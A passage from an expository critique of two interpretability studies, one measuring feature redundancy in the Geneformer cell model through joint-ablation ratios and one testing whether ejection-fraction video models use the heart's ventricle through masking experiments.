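where d is the average change in a later feature, measured in standard deviations. One sentence in the paper describes the ratio the other way round, as the sum's share of the joint effect, but the formula and the way Kendiukhov classifies the results leave no doubt. A ratio below 1 means that removing the features together has less effect than the separate effects added up.

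Among features with related labels, the median ratio was 0.74 for 20 pairs and the average was 0.59 for seven triplets. Kendiukhov also examined 5,000 responses in later features across all eight triplets tested, and the joint effect exceeded the sum in only seven of those responses. Kendiukhov concludes that the model is massively redundant.

Backup components would instead give a ratio above 1. The table applies the same formula to simple two-component systems, including the backup and erasure systems described earlier.

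| Arrangement | Loss from each alone | Loss from both | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup system | 0.5 and 0 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Independent contributions | 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Both act on a target that cannot fall below zero | 0.8 and 0.7 | 1 | 0.67 |
| One component acts only through the other | 1 and 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| AND gate | 1 and 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Erasure system | 0.5 and −2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

An AND gate also gives a ratio below 1, because removing one input already switches it off. The fact that the joint effect almost never exceeded the sum therefore doesn't show, as Kendiukhov infers, that the model has no gates that require several features at once. Kendiukhov's labels would fit an experiment that adds features to a run in which they are all missing. In that experiment, two duplicates together add less than the sum of their separate contributions, and the two inputs of an AND gate add more.

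At least some of the low ratios are probably due to features acting in series. Each triplet took one feature from layer 0, one from layer 5 and one from layer 11, so an earlier feature could act through a later one. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, found such chains in the same model. Removing a DNA-damage feature in layer 0 strongly reduced a feature with the same label in layer 5 (d = −3.84), and removing the layer 5 feature reduced a cell-division feature in layer 17 (d = −2.66). If removing the first feature has already weakened the second, removing the second as well has less effect than removing it alone.

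The third feature's contribution is also evidence against backup, because a backup should matter more after the others are gone. Once the first two features were gone, removing the third typically changed the later features by only 0.006 to 0.184 standard deviations, depending on the triplet.

The fall in the ratio from pairs to triplets also doesn't show that redundancy deepens. If each component in a chain acts only through the next, removing one causes the same loss as removing several, so the ratio is 1/2 for two components and 1/3 for three. A target that can't fall below zero also limits the joint effect, however many features contribute to it.

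Another weakness of the ratio is that it adds up absolute values, so two opposite effects give a large sum even when they cancel, as in the erasure system. In the study of chains, about a fifth of the significant effects were increases and the rest were reductions, so some features may well have had opposite effects on the same target.

It is also unclear whether the ratio is related to shared biological content. Kendiukhov tested one triplet that combined features for DNA damage and cell division. Its ratio was 0.56, about as low as for the triplets with matching labels. The two processes are linked in cells, so a better comparison would use unrelated features from the same three layers.

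"Redundancy" in this work therefore means that the features' effects overlap, not that one feature can replace another. In the study of chains, Kendiukhov interprets the many reductions as a sign that features carry necessary information, because later features lose activity without them. "Necessary" is a better description than "redundant" for a feature whose removal alone has a large effect. Geneformer may still contain backups elsewhere, but these ratios are not evidence for them.

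### Masking the ventricle in two frames or in the whole clip

The input can also be redundant, because several parts of an image or video may carry the same information. Han and Kim (2026), in *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models*, studied two models that estimate the ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the heart's left ventricle pumps out with each beat. The models were VideoMAE, a video transformer, and R(2+1)D, a convolutional network. Both take a 32-frame ultrasound clip as input. In each clip, experts had traced the ventricle in the two frames that define the ejection fraction, when the ventricle is fullest and when it is emptiest.

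Attribution maps, which mark the parts of an input that seem to influence a model, highlighted the ventricle in both models. Their overlap with the experts' tracing was 3.55 times the chance level for VideoMAE and 4.20 times for R(2+1)D.

To test whether the models used the ventricle, Han and Kim divided each frame into a 7 × 7 grid and filled the cells covering the ventricle with pixels sampled from elsewhere in the ultrasound image. This destroys the ventricle's structure without leaving a black area, which might itself affect the model's estimate. As a control, they filled the same number of cells outside both the ventricle and the region that the attribution map highlighted. They compared how much each change moved the estimate.

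When Han and Kim masked the ventricle in every frame, VideoMAE's estimate moved twice as much as it did with the control, which shows that the model uses the ventricle. Masking only the two traced frames did not reveal this. The estimate then moved by 0.0173 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.0182 for the control, a ratio of 0.95. For R(2+1)D, masking the ventricle in every frame gave a ratio of 6.0. Repeating the every-frame measurement with new random fillings gave consistent results, with a reliability of 0.90 to 0.98.

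Han and Kim attribute the reversal to redundancy across frames. With two frames masked, the other 30 still show the ventricle, and the model can estimate the ejection fraction from them. This is plausible because neighbouring frames show the ventricle at nearly the same size. The attribution maps also gave the two traced frames no more weight than an even spread over the clip would.

But masking two frames removes only a sixteenth of what masking the whole clip removes, so the effect could be small without any redundancy. Suppose the ventricle in each pair of frames independently shifts the estimate by 0.002 in the same direction. That shift would be hard to detect when masking any region of that size moves the estimate by about 0.018, but over all 16 pairs the shifts would add up to 0.032. Han and Kim could separate the two explanations by masking 4, 8 and 16 frames. The effect would grow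 steadily if the contributions were independent, whereas redundancy would keep it small until few unmasked frames remained. They could also leave the ventricle visible in only two frames and check whether the estimate recovers.

Even with the whole clip masked, many individual cases showed no effect. Han and Kim also masked the region outside the ventricle that the attribution map had highlighted. In 62% of VideoMAE's cases, neither this mask nor the ventricle mask changed the estimate appreciably more than the control did. The same was true in 13% of cases for R(2+1)D, the more accurate model.

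In those VideoMAE cases, the attribution maps still overlapped the ventricle at 3.39 times the chance level. Across all VideoMAE cases, the amount of overlap was no better than chance at predicting when the model depended on the ventricle (AUROC 0.515). So a map can highlight the right anatomy whether or not the model uses it in that case.

Han and Kim treat the 62% as cases in which the model does not use the ventricle, but they acknowledge that the surrounding heart muscle could supply equivalent information. A model that relied on the muscle would appear not to use the ventricle. The second mask only partly addresses this, because they applied the two masks separately. If the ventricle and the highlighted region each carried enough information for the estimate, masking either one alone would have no effect. Masking both regions in every frame would test this.
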